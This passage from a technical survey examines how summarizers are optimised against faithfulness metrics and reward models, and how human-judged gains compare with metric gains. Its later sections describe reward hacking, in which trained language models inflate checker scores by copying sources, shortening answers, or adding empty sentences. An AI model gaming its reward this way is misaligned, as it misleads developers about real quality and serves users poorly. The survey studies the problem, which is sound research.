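With the weak constraint, the share of summaries that people judged faithful rose by 29 percentage points, almost exactly as much as the share the classifier accepted. This gain is far larger than the 6 points from reranking or the 13 from lookahead that Wan and colleagues found on XSum, although their raters and summarizer were different. The low figure for the references agrees well with what Maynez and colleagues found.

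The 29-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The published margins of error, about 5 or 6 points, treat all 300 answers per system as independent, but the raters' answers were correlated. Raters were unanimous about faithfulness in 60% of cases, which corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of roughly 0.4, given that about 35% of all answers were "yes". Even if each system had only 100 independent verdicts, the gain would be more than four standard errors. The 12-point gain with the strong constraint is less certain, with a $p$ between about 0.002 and 0.08 depending on how independent the answers were.

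### What the entailment reward changed

With the weak constraint, the average summary shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens, which left fewer opportunities for error. If errors were spread evenly over the text, this cut alone would raise the share of faithful summaries from 27% to about 35%. The rest of the gain must come from removing or changing the parts more likely to contain errors. Copying contributed little, as the average copied fragment stayed at about one token.

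Roit and colleagues tracked 60 of the strongly constrained version's summaries that changed classification during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model dropped a detail such as a place, a time or a cause. In 13, it replaced a detail with a broader one, for example "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". In 16, it changed the claim itself.

The ratings for the main idea also rose, from 62% to 78%, so the model did not become more faithful by writing about trivial matters. But the main-idea question doesn't measure how much information a summary contains. A summary that drops a place or a date still captures the main idea and may seem more concise, so none of the four questions penalises the loss. Some of the increase may follow from the gain in faithfulness, because the guidelines required raters to answer "no" when errors made the main idea unrecoverable.

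The classifier's mistakes limit what the reward can achieve. It labelled 95% of the weakly constrained model's summaries as faithful, while raters judged only 57% faithful. By majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries were unfaithful, and 28 of those had small additions such as names, numbers or job titles. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his post. Roit and colleagues accept that he held it, so the addition was true but unfaithful. The classifier had approved most of these summaries, possibly because it also relied on background knowledge, and further training on its labels would not remove the additions.

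### Preference pairs from source-based metrics

Later work often uses preference pairs instead of a numerical reward. In *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used FactCC to divide PEGASUS's candidate summaries for XSum into factual and non-factual ones, then used ROUGE to pick the best from each group as training examples. When they used FactCC for both steps, the trained model's factuality score hardly changed (29.8 instead of 30.5), but its ROUGE score fell from 39.5 to 38.3. Because this comparison uses automatic scores, it mainly shows that the ROUGE step keeps summaries close to the references, which is a doubtful benefit on XSum.

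Ye and colleagues dropped ROUGE and needed only source documents. For each document, the model generated two similar summaries, for example the two most probable ones from beam search. They scored both summaries with SummaC and SBERTScore, which compares each summary sentence with the most similar source sentence. They kept a pair for training only if both metrics scored the same summary higher, which excluded between 27% and 37% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. They then trained the model on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation.

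AlignScore and FactCC took no part in choosing the pairs, so they serve as held-out metrics. These are the results on XSum, where the last column is the share of 500 comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the tuned model's summary to the untuned one's:

| Model | AlignScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L | Tuned summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | 65.7 → 83.3 | 36.4 → 33.9 | 51.4% |
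| GPT-J (6B) | 59.7 → 75.8 | 62.4 → 80.6 | 25.0 → 22.3 | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 86.1 → 88.7 | 75.1 → 77.4 | 19.2 → 18.3 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (7B) | 82.5 → 83.2 | 75.9 → 80.5 | 14.8 → 14.0 | 39.0% |

Filtering out disagreements gave better results than training on the unfiltered pairs in 11 of 16 comparisons. The gain was largest for BART on XSum, where filtering raised AlignScore from 78.5 to 86.6.

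No human raters compared the summaries from before and after training, so the size of the real improvement is unknown. BART's 25-point gain on AlignScore is about as large as the human-judged gain from the entailment reward, and it may well be mostly real. But AlignScore, like SummaC, matches pieces of the summary to pieces of the source, so the two probably share some errors. FactCC is no more reliable, since it rose far more than human-judged faithfulness in Wan and colleagues' reranking experiment, although that experiment optimised a score that included FactCC.

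The two newer models gained much less, presumably because their summaries were already mostly faithful. To confirm a gain the size of Llama's 2.6-point gain on AlignScore, human raters would need to judge thousands of summaries to detect the difference in the share that are faithful.

GPT-4o-mini preferred the untuned summaries in seven of the eight comparisons across XSum and the Reddit posts, five of them by a margin too large to be chance. The prompt was mainly about coverage of the important points, so this isn't evidence against a gain in faithfulness. In its explanations, GPT-4o-mini mostly praised the untuned summaries for their detail. Ye and colleagues think their models learned to leave out details that might be wrong, much as T5-XXL did under the entailment reward. A reader who wants those details could reasonably prefer the less faithful summary.

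The same experiments included a method without a metric, proposed by Choi and colleagues in 2024. It assumes that the beam search summary is always better than one generated in another way, and trains the model on those pairs. For GPT-J on XSum, this lowered AlignScore from 59.7 to 53.5 but raised FactCC from 62.4 to 73.8. At least one of these two held-out metrics must be misleading, and only comparing the summaries with the articles could establish which.

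Some recent papers describe scores from models in terms that suggest human evaluation. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (Mei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports "human preference" for dialogue summaries, but a 72-billion-parameter language model produced the ratings.

### Biographies and medical answers

A related experiment outside summarization did include a human check. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 1 write short biographies of well-known people and answer medical questions. FactScore, an automatic fact-checker, split each text into single claims and calculated the share that Wikipedia supports. Direct preference optimisation then trained the model to prefer the text with the higher share in each pair written for the same prompt.

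Online workers then received the texts with the title of the relevant Wikipedia article and counted all the facts and the incorrect ones:

| Task | Correct facts, human count | Correct facts, FactScore |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 58.2% → 84.6% | 66.9% → 92.1% |
| Medical answers | 66.2% → 83.8% | 53.4% → 80.6% |

On biographies, the human-judged gain was 26 points, as large as the gain in FactScore, the optimised metric. On medical answers, the human-judged gain was 18 points, while FactScore rose by 27. Tian and colleagues don't report how many texts or workers these averages come from. In their main results, FactScore for medical answers rose only from 63.0% to 70.7%, so the texts in the human check may have been unusually favourable.

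The experiment shows that human raters can confirm gains from training on an automatic checker, but writing biographies differs from summarization in ways that probably make such gains easier to achieve. The model writes from memory, without a source document, and over 40% of the facts in the original biographies were wrong, which left plenty to correct. The raters also judged truth according to Wikipedia, so a true detail that would be an extrinsic error in a summary counts as correct in a biography.

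These figures are shares of correct facts, whereas Roit and colleagues counted summaries without any unsupported claim, and the two measures can differ widely. If errors were independent, a biography with 18 facts, each with an 84.6% chance of being correct, would be free of errors only about 5% of the time.

### ROUGE and entailment rewards on faithfulness alone

Almost none of the human evidence on ROUGE rewards measures faithfulness separately from readability, relevance and overall quality. Paulus et al. and Scialom et al. asked raters about other qualities, while Böhm et al. and Chen and Bansal combined faithfulness with several of them. For the entailment reward, raters judged faithfulness separately before and after training, with gains of 12 and 29 points. A fair comparison would train one summarizer on each reward and have the same raters check both summarizers' output against the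 source. The existing results can't replace that comparison, because the ROUGE experiments used small models from before 2020 that often struggled to write coherent sentences.

On XSum, a ROUGE reward would probably fall well short of the entailment reward's result, because it trains a model to match references that raters found no more faithful than summaries from an ordinarily trained T5-XXL. The result on CNN/DailyMail is harder to predict because its references are cleaner. Having human raters compare BRIO with BART would help settle whether BRIO's low FactCC score on that dataset reflects a loss of faithfulness or only new wording.

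## What happens as optimisation gets stronger

Almost every human evaluation of an optimised summarizer compares a single optimised version with the original. That measures the gain at one strength of optimisation, but it can't show whether stronger optimisation would increase the gain or eliminate it.

In reranking, developers push harder by generating more candidates. In training, they run more steps or weaken the penalty that holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a developer selects candidates with one of two invented metrics, X and Y, and people measure the gain in faithfulness in standard deviations:

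| Candidates per document | Gain with metric X | Gain with metric Y |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 4,096 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

In a study with four candidates, Y would look better, and with 16 the two metrics would look equally good. Only the larger pools show that the gains from X level off while those from Y disappear. The decline with Y is called overoptimisation, which means raising a metric past the point at which the quality it stands for stops improving or falls. The linear selection formula can't produce such a decline, because $r\,e_n$ keeps growing with $n$ for any positive correlation.

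### Choosing from up to 2,048 Reddit summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, varied the strength of optimisation and had people judge the summaries. They used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, which served as references. Language models trained to imitate these references wrote new summaries, and paid labellers compared them in pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model to score a summary given its post, so that the scores would predict which of two summaries a labeller would prefer.

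A supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post. Stiennon and colleagues picked the best of $N$ by ROUGE or by one of three reward models, and plotted how often labellers preferred the result. With ROUGE, preference peaked at a smaller $N$ and at a substantially lower rate than with any of the reward models. Quality also appeared to fall much faster after the peak. They presumably computed ROUGE against the post writer's own summary, in which case the poor result was not caused by a reranker that predicted ROUGE badly.

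They also measured how often ROUGE and other measures picked the same summary as a labeller. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, as they do in reranking:

| Model that wrote both summaries | ROUGE | Longer summary | Reward model (6.7B) | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3B | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Supervised, 6.7B | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
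| Trained on human feedback, 6.7B | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

In the normal model, 57.7% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. That is respectable for candidates from one summarization model, but selecting strongly for high ROUGE still failed.

ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to chance on summaries from the model trained on human feedback. Those summaries were harder to tell apart, since agreement between labellers also dropped, from 21 points above chance to 10. But picking the longer summary matched labellers' choices more often than ROUGE did. This shows that ROUGE couldn't distinguish between summaries that were already good. It isn't overoptimisation of ROUGE, because the model had not trained on it.

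The labellers judged overall quality, which includes coverage. Stiennon and colleagues also collected separate ratings of accuracy, meaning how fully the post supports what the summary states. The models trained on human feedback scored higher than the supervised ones on accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and especially on coverage. But these ratings compare finished models and do not track accuracy as $N$ grows, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether selecting by ROUGE made the summaries less faithful or only worse in other ways.

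The accuracy result also seems to conflict with the drops in AlignScore that Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson found after training on overall preferences. The results may both be right, since the models and training methods differed. Labellers may also have given higher accuracy ratings to summaries they liked for their coverage.

Reward models also fail under strong optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against an early reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for diverging from the original model. As the penalty weakened, labellers at first preferred the summaries, then liked them less and less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

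### Gao's curves

Measuring human preference at many optimisation strengths is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

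They measured the strength of optimisation by how far the outputs had moved from those of the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, taken over outputs of the optimised model $\pi$, and $d$ is its square root:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

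Picking the best of $n$ candidates has an exact KL if no scores tie. Let $u$ be a candidate's percentile on the metric, between 0 and 1. Percentiles are uniform before selection, and the winner's has density $nu^{n-1}$. The average of $\log u$ for the winner is $-1/n$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\log n+(n-1)\left(-\frac1n\right)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.19 for two candidates, 1.8 for 16 and 6.6 for 2,048. Optimisation strength grows slowly with the number of candidates, which is one reason small reranking experiments rarely reach a peak.

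The gold score $R$, set to zero for the original model, followed different curves for the two methods:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it erodes, with different values for each method. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and the second at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Metrics X and Y follow the first curve, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$ for X and $\alpha=0.73$ and $\beta=0.27$ for Y. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, then confirmed its predictions at $n=60{,}000$.

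The proxy's own score showed no such peak. It kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to $d$, though no formula fitted it well. A developer who watches only the optimised metric would therefore miss the peak. Oracle scores don't reveal it either. Soetedjo and colleagues report that these were often more than double their reranker's best score, and interpret the gap as room for improvement. The metric could rise that far, but part of the rise may come after the summaries have stopped getting better for readers.

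KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than reranking for the same effect. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. Larger proxies and more training data both delayed the decline in gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

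Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why true quality can fall short of what the metric predicts. Independent, well-behaved noise in the metric, as in the normal model, shrinks the gain but never turns it negative. They attribute actual declines mainly to outputs unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range of lengths, but optimisation can produce answers far outside that range, where the pattern may no longer hold.

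The main weakness is that the "true" reward came from a model. The experiment therefore doesn't capture where this gold model and people disagree, and the two reward models may share errors, which would make optimisation look less harmful than it is. The task was instruction following rather than summarisation, and the experiment did not isolate faithfulness. Stiennon and colleagues' human results support the general shape of the curves but not particular values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

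Later work has mostly continued to use models in place of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from earlier reinforcement learning work to methods that train directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward. The curve fitted well, so dropping the explicit reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

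*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,K\}}$, so increasing KL beyond about $\log M$ gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Reranking $n$ candidates gives a KL of about $\log n-1$, so the number of candidates worth generating would grow roughly in proportion to $M$. The gold judge was a 70-billion-parameter model.

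### Human ratings in translation

Summarization mostly lacks human error ratings of outputs selected from a large pool by many different metrics, but machine translation has them. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) generated 128 translations of each passage with Gemini 1.0 Pro. They chose among these either by minimum Bayes risk decoding or directly with a metric that reads the source. Raters then did professional-style error annotation on 400 passages in each of six language pairs, with the same rater judging all the translations of a passage. The score weighted errors by severity, so lower was better.

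Choosing translations by a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, in which the model takes its most probable next token at each step. In four cases the chosen translations were significantly worse, even though other neural metrics gave them better scores. For example, raters found the translations chosen by MetricX-QE, a metric that reads the source, worse than the greedy ones, but six other neural metrics scored them higher. Held-out metrics from the same broad family therefore wrongly indicated an improvement.

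For languages with plenty of training data, selecting translations with a single metric generally improved fluency, but it reduced accuracy in most of the language pairs. On Chinese user reviews translated into English, minimum Bayes risk decoding with MetricX cut the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36. In another passage, a seller says an item has not shipped yet, but the chosen translation says it is out of stock.

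Kovacs and colleagues got better results with an ensemble of metrics. They ranked the 128 translations by each metric, then picked the one with the best average rank. Translations picked by the best ensemble had significantly fewer errors overall than those from greedy decoding, probably because a translation that scores too high on one metric seldom does so on the others.

Kovacs and colleagues tested only one pool size, so their experiment can't locate a peak. Earlier human studies had found that selecting with a single metric helped, and they suspect that base translations have since become too good for the gain in fluency to outweigh the bias. Current summarizers likewise have little fluency left to gain. I expect the warning about related metrics to apply to summarization too, and the case for combining metrics is consistent with Wan and colleagues' findings on XSum.

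 Accuracy errors are a different matter, because a translation that omits something is inaccurate, while a summary that omits something can still be faithful.

### Metrics and reward models

Results about reward models are relevant to summarization metrics because a metric used to train a summarizer is a reward model. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that researchers nevertheless treat the two as separate subjects, and reports that fewer than 10% of the citations it counted went from one field to the other.

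Gehrmann points out that Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward models with ROUGE but not with the semantic similarity metrics available at the time. Their experiment therefore shows that a learned preference model holds up better than word overlap when used to select summaries, but it doesn't show how well SummaC or MiniCheck would hold up.

Specialised metrics can still beat general judges. Gehrmann tested language models as judges on SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements that includes whether an article supports its summary. The best model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained on the same kind of data. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89% of summaries, while human raters agreed on 73%, which suggests the two models share errors. Using one to check a summarizer optimised on the other would be a weak test.

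He recommends that the fields share methods but keep their tools apart, since a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

### Faithfulness at more than one strength

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the strength of optimisation and had people rate faithfulness at each level. The nearest human evidence is Roit and colleagues' 2023 experiment with an entailment reward. Loosening the constraint on optimisation raised the human-judged gain from 12 points to 29, while the classifier's gain rose from 19 points to 31. Faithfulness had evidently not peaked, but the two versions also differed in how randomly they sampled. Three levels of optimisation also can't show what would happen if it were stronger still.

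Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tried to predict the curve from existing ratings, including SummEval's ratings of consistency. Instead of generating new summaries, they gradually gave more weight to those with high metric scores and recalculated the average human rating. For weak optimisation, the gain is approximately

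$$A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}+B\,\mathrm{KL}$$

which has the same form as Gao's best-of-$n$ curve, with $A=\alpha$ and $B=-\beta$. The first coefficient is proportional to the correlation between metric and rating. The second depends on what happens among the highest-scoring summaries, which a correlation can't reveal.

With three general-purpose reward models as the metric, consistency rose by 0.05 to 0.07 points on the five-point scale at a KL of 0.10. By that point, the negative second term had removed about a fifth to a quarter of the initial gain in consistency and roughly a tenth of the gain in relevance. Faithfulness gains flattened sooner, perhaps because most of SummEval's summaries were already near the top of the consistency scale.

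A KL of 0.10 is weaker optimisation than choosing the better of two candidates, and Choi and colleagues warn against taking a negative $B$ to predict a decline. Their weighting also mixed articles and summarizers, so some of the gain may come from favouring easier articles. In a separate calculation, they compared only summaries of the same article, using one human rater as the metric and the others as the judges. Averaged over SummEval's four qualities, the gain was 0.23 points with two draws, 0.44 with eight and 0.50 with 64. The gain levelled off without falling, but each article had only 16 summaries to draw from.

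Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, varied the size of the candidate pool for newly generated summaries. Their system splits the candidates into sentences and assembles a summary from those that score well for support, relevance and variety. As the beam grew from 4 to 8 and then 12 candidates, MiniCheck and AlignScore scores rose, but those on two other factuality metrics, FactKB and FaithLens, did not always. Human raters found the system's summaries more consistent than ordinary output, but they did not compare summaries made with different pool sizes.

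A summarizer optimised strongly enough against a source-based metric can learn to copy its source, as happened in one training run. Raters would correctly judge the copied text faithful, however poor a summary it made, so even a full set of faithfulness ratings might not reveal the loss of quality.

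## Metric gains from copying, shortening and empty sentences

A model can raise its score on a source-based metric without getting any better at making supported statements. It can copy more of the source, say less, or add sentences that claim nothing. Suppose a summarizer turns the library item into "The council will shut a library. Parents have protested." The item supports only the first sentence, so a metric that reports the share of supported sentences gives 50%. Each of these changes raises it:

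| Change | New summary | Supported sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The council will shut a library. Parents have protested. The books will go to a school. | 2 of 3 |
| Shortening | The council will shut a library. | 1 of 1 |
| Empty sentence | The council will shut a library. Parents have protested. The article discusses a decision. | 2 of 3 |

Shortening removes the unsupported claim, but the other two changes leave it in, so under the strict definition they leave the summary as unfaithful as before. If a copied sentence replaced the claim about parents, the summary would be faithful, but the model would be no better at putting the news into its own words.

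### Comparing systems that copy equally

*FEQA* (2020) found that errors become more frequent as summary sentences move further from the source's wording. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) asked how much of the reported progress in faithfulness came from copying. They sorted a dataset's training examples into four groups by how much the reference summaries copy from the source, and trained BART separately on each group. None of the four models had any method for avoiding errors, so comparing them shows how faithful a summarizer becomes just by copying more.

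One of their datasets was Gigaword, where the model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article. They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that also occur in the source. For 200 articles, three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each headline was faithful. As coverage rose across the four models from 50% to 61%, 74% and 87%, the share of "faithful" judgements rose from 72% to 80%, 87% and 89%.

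The last column below estimates the faithfulness of a control model with the same coverage, by drawing straight lines between those four points:

| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Control at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training filtered by DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

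Loss truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts worst. The DAE method trains only on the parts of reference summaries that the DAE metric accepts, so it is a form of metric optimisation. Both beat ordinary BART by 3 or 4 points, but neither beats the control. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that such improvements come mainly from copying.

The Gigaword figures don't quite support that conclusion. The DAE method raised coverage by only 2 points, which corresponds to a faithfulness gain of about 0.4 points on this part of the control curve, but faithfulness rose by 3 points. Ordinary BART was already well below the curve. The model trained on the third group copied less than ordinary BART and was still more faithful. The comparison shows that the two methods did no better than a simple choice of training examples, but most of their gain over ordinary BART came from something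 other than copying. Each score is also uncertain by about 1.5 to 2.5 points, so a one-point gap from the curve means little. On the second dataset, Wikihow, the DAE method scored slightly above the curve.

The selector reranks the four control models' outputs. It uses a version of FactCC fine-tuned on the human labels, and picks the output that copies least among those rated faithful. The selected headlines copied much less than ordinary BART's and were at least as faithful, so copying cannot explain their faithfulness. When the headlines were selected using human labels instead of FactCC, 98% of judgements were "faithful" at a coverage of 64%. The 98% is too optimistic, because the same labels were used to select the headlines and to score them.

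### Changing how much one model copies

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied copying without retraining the model. While BART writes, their method multiplies the probability of a summary by

$$2^{-L^2/h^2}$$

for every copied fragment of $L$ words. With $h=4$, a copied run of four words halves the probability, and a run of eight divides it by 16. A smaller $h$ penalises copying more, and using the inverse rewards it.

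They measured rewording on a scale where a summary that copies whole sentences in order scores 0 and one that shares almost no wording with the source scores near 100. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test judged 600 summaries at each of 17 settings. Each judgement covered one random sentence of the summary, so the percentages below are higher than they would be for whole summaries of several sentences.

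| Setting | CNN/DailyMail: rewording | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | XSum: rewording | XSum: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rewarded ($h=2$) | 9.7 | 94.8% | 74.5 | 51.7% |
| No constraint | 17.6 | 91.2% | 80.8 | 45.3% |
| Copying penalised ($h=4$) | 43.5 | 87.0% | 84.0 | 43.7% |
| Copying penalised more ($h=2$) | 70.8 | 76.7% | 88.3 | 40.7% |

Faithfulness fell with each increase in rewording, but copying explains only part of the difference between the two models. Dreyer and colleagues fitted a line to each model's results and estimated its faithfulness at a rewording score of 50, which gave 84.4% for the CNN/DailyMail model and 56.7% for the XSum model. The gap is therefore 28 points when both models copy equally, compared with 46 points when they are unconstrained. The XSum figure is a slight extrapolation, because that model's rewording score only fell to 55.8 even with a stronger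 reward for copying. XSum's references contain many unsupported details, which are a likely cause of the remaining gap.

The workers saw only the nine article sentences most similar to the summary sentence they were judging. This could make reworded sentences look worse than they are, since their evidence may be spread across the article. Still, across seven sets of summaries, the workers' results correlated at 0.88 with those of professional editors who had read the full articles.

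Both experiments suggest testing a claimed improvement by measuring how faithfulness changes with copying in systems not optimised for faithfulness, then comparing the new system with that curve at its own level of copying. A system that has only moved along the curve has become more faithful by rewording less, while one above it has improved in some other way.

Dreyer and colleagues also propose a single adjusted score, $(2F+A)/3$, where $F$ is faithfulness and $A$ is rewording. This score can mislead because more rewording can outweigh a loss of faithfulness. On CNN/DailyMail, the unconstrained summaries score 66.7 and the most reworded ones score 74.7, although the share of unfaithful sentences rises from 9% to 23%. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that no weighting is correct in advance.

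### Is more copying a real gain?

A summary that copies more of its source is more faithful by definition, except where a copied sentence misleads out of context. The human ratings in both experiments confirm this, and readers of a medical record or a contract may well want the original wording. A gain from copying counts if the question is only whether people find the new summaries more faithful.

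Copying also makes checking easier. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 answer questions almost entirely in marked quotations and then rewrite the answers more and more freely. Screened crowd workers took over 40% longer to verify a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one. (An ordinary summary doesn't mark its copied passages, so its readers would save less time.)

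Copying removes most of what makes a summary useful to the reader. The workers in that study rated the freer answers as more fluent and more useful. For a question about how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoting version strung together nine quotations, including how to use the needle and the test strip. A rewritten version covered the same material in four sentences. A rewritten answer can also include a conclusion that no source sentence states, for example that the directors of two films come from different countries. Raters of news summaries showed a similar preference. When Dreyer and colleagues mildly penalised copying on CNN/DailyMail, raters found the reworded summary more informative in 46.5% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 36.5%, although faithfulness had fallen by 4 points.

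A gain from copying also isn't evidence that the model is more faithful in the sentences it still writes itself. If a developer later asks for shorter or simpler summaries, the model has to reword again, and its errors may return. Developers can get this gain without optimising a model, since copying an article's first three sentences earned a nearly perfect consistency rating in SummEval.

### Harmless edits and empty phrases

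Copying raises both the metric and faithfulness, but other changes raise only the metric. In a 2024 study, revised in November 2025, Ramprasad and Wallace used machine-written summaries with errors, each paired with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 edit the summaries without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing or simplifying them. A good metric's score should rise for the corrections and stay the same for GPT-4's edits.

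Correcting the error in a summary did not meaningfully raise its SummaC or QuestEval score. SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scores rose when GPT-4 added an irrelevant sentence from the source and left the error in place, often by at least as much as for a real correction. MiniCheck and UniEval scores also tended to fall when a sentence was reworded to express the same meaning with a "not". Only GPT-4o-mini, prompted to score consistency, reliably gave corrected summaries higher scores, and its scores hardly changed with the other edits.

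Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for phrases that raise scores on their own. They searched the highest-scoring summaries for typical word pairs and arrived at "the document discusses", which isn't even a sentence. A second phrase simply asserts that the summary agrees with the document. On SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, such a phrase alone scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding it to the end of a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction. These are some of their more striking examples:

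| Metric | Original summary | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

In the last two rows, the new score is the average of the other two, so an empty sentence that scores near 1 raises the score of any summary with a lower average. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the mean would prevent this, because adding a sentence cannot raise the minimum. A model could still raise its score by deleting sentences or replacing them with copied ones.

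GPT-4o-mini's score barely moved when Ramprasad and Wallace added the phrases. They don't isolate the reason, but GPT-4o-mini gives one judgement on the whole summary, so the phrases can't inflate an average over sentences. However, in the test with altered Wikipedia articles, its scores separated supported from unsupported summaries less clearly when an article contradicted the model's background knowledge. A summarizer optimised against such a judge could learn to add correct background that isn't in the source, which is an extrinsic error.

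Metrics also depend on surface features in less artificial cases. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human labels from features such as word overlap and length. Every metric did worse on the summaries where this classifier was confident but wrong. Some of the drop is expected, since any metric that responds to overlap must do badly where overlap is misleading, and the human labels are probably wrong more often on these summaries. But the prompted model, MiniCheck and UniEval held up better than SummaC and QuestEval.

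Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the harmless edits on summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers. Scores from a newer MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters changed little, except when an edit introduced a negation. AlignScore scores dropped sharply on paraphrased legal summaries. MiniCheck's stability may be partly due to its scores already being low. With short retrieved passages as evidence, it gave expert-written story summaries an average of only 0.11 to 0.19. GPT-4o made the edits and no person checked them, so a few may have changed the meaning.

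### Training on the share of supported sentences

Researchers designed the misleading edits in those tests, but training can find similar ones on its own. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found this in a related task, where a language model received a question and a few retrieved passages and wrote a long answer that the passages should support. The reward was the share of the answer's sentences that the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck accepted. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more probable.

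These results are for the model Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of factual questions. Copying is the percentage of words in verbatim runs of at least five words. An empty sentence is one that MiniCheck accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Copying | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
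|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward and drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward and copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Training on the reward alone brought the score close to its maximum but made the answers much less useful. After training, 81% of the answers contained no sentence that the model had written itself, up from 15%. Llama-3.1-8B instead learned to answer with sentences such as "A film was made", which earned a reward of 99.8 but contained the expected answer only 0.5% of the time.

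A short derivation shows why copying pays. Let $\rho$ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, so that the model wrote the remaining $1-\rho$ itself. (Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words are in verbatim runs.) Suppose the checker accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_a$ of the model's own. The copied sentences then add $\rho s_c$ to the reward $R$, and the model's own add $(1-\rho)\,s_a$. Collecting the terms in $\rho$ gives

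$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

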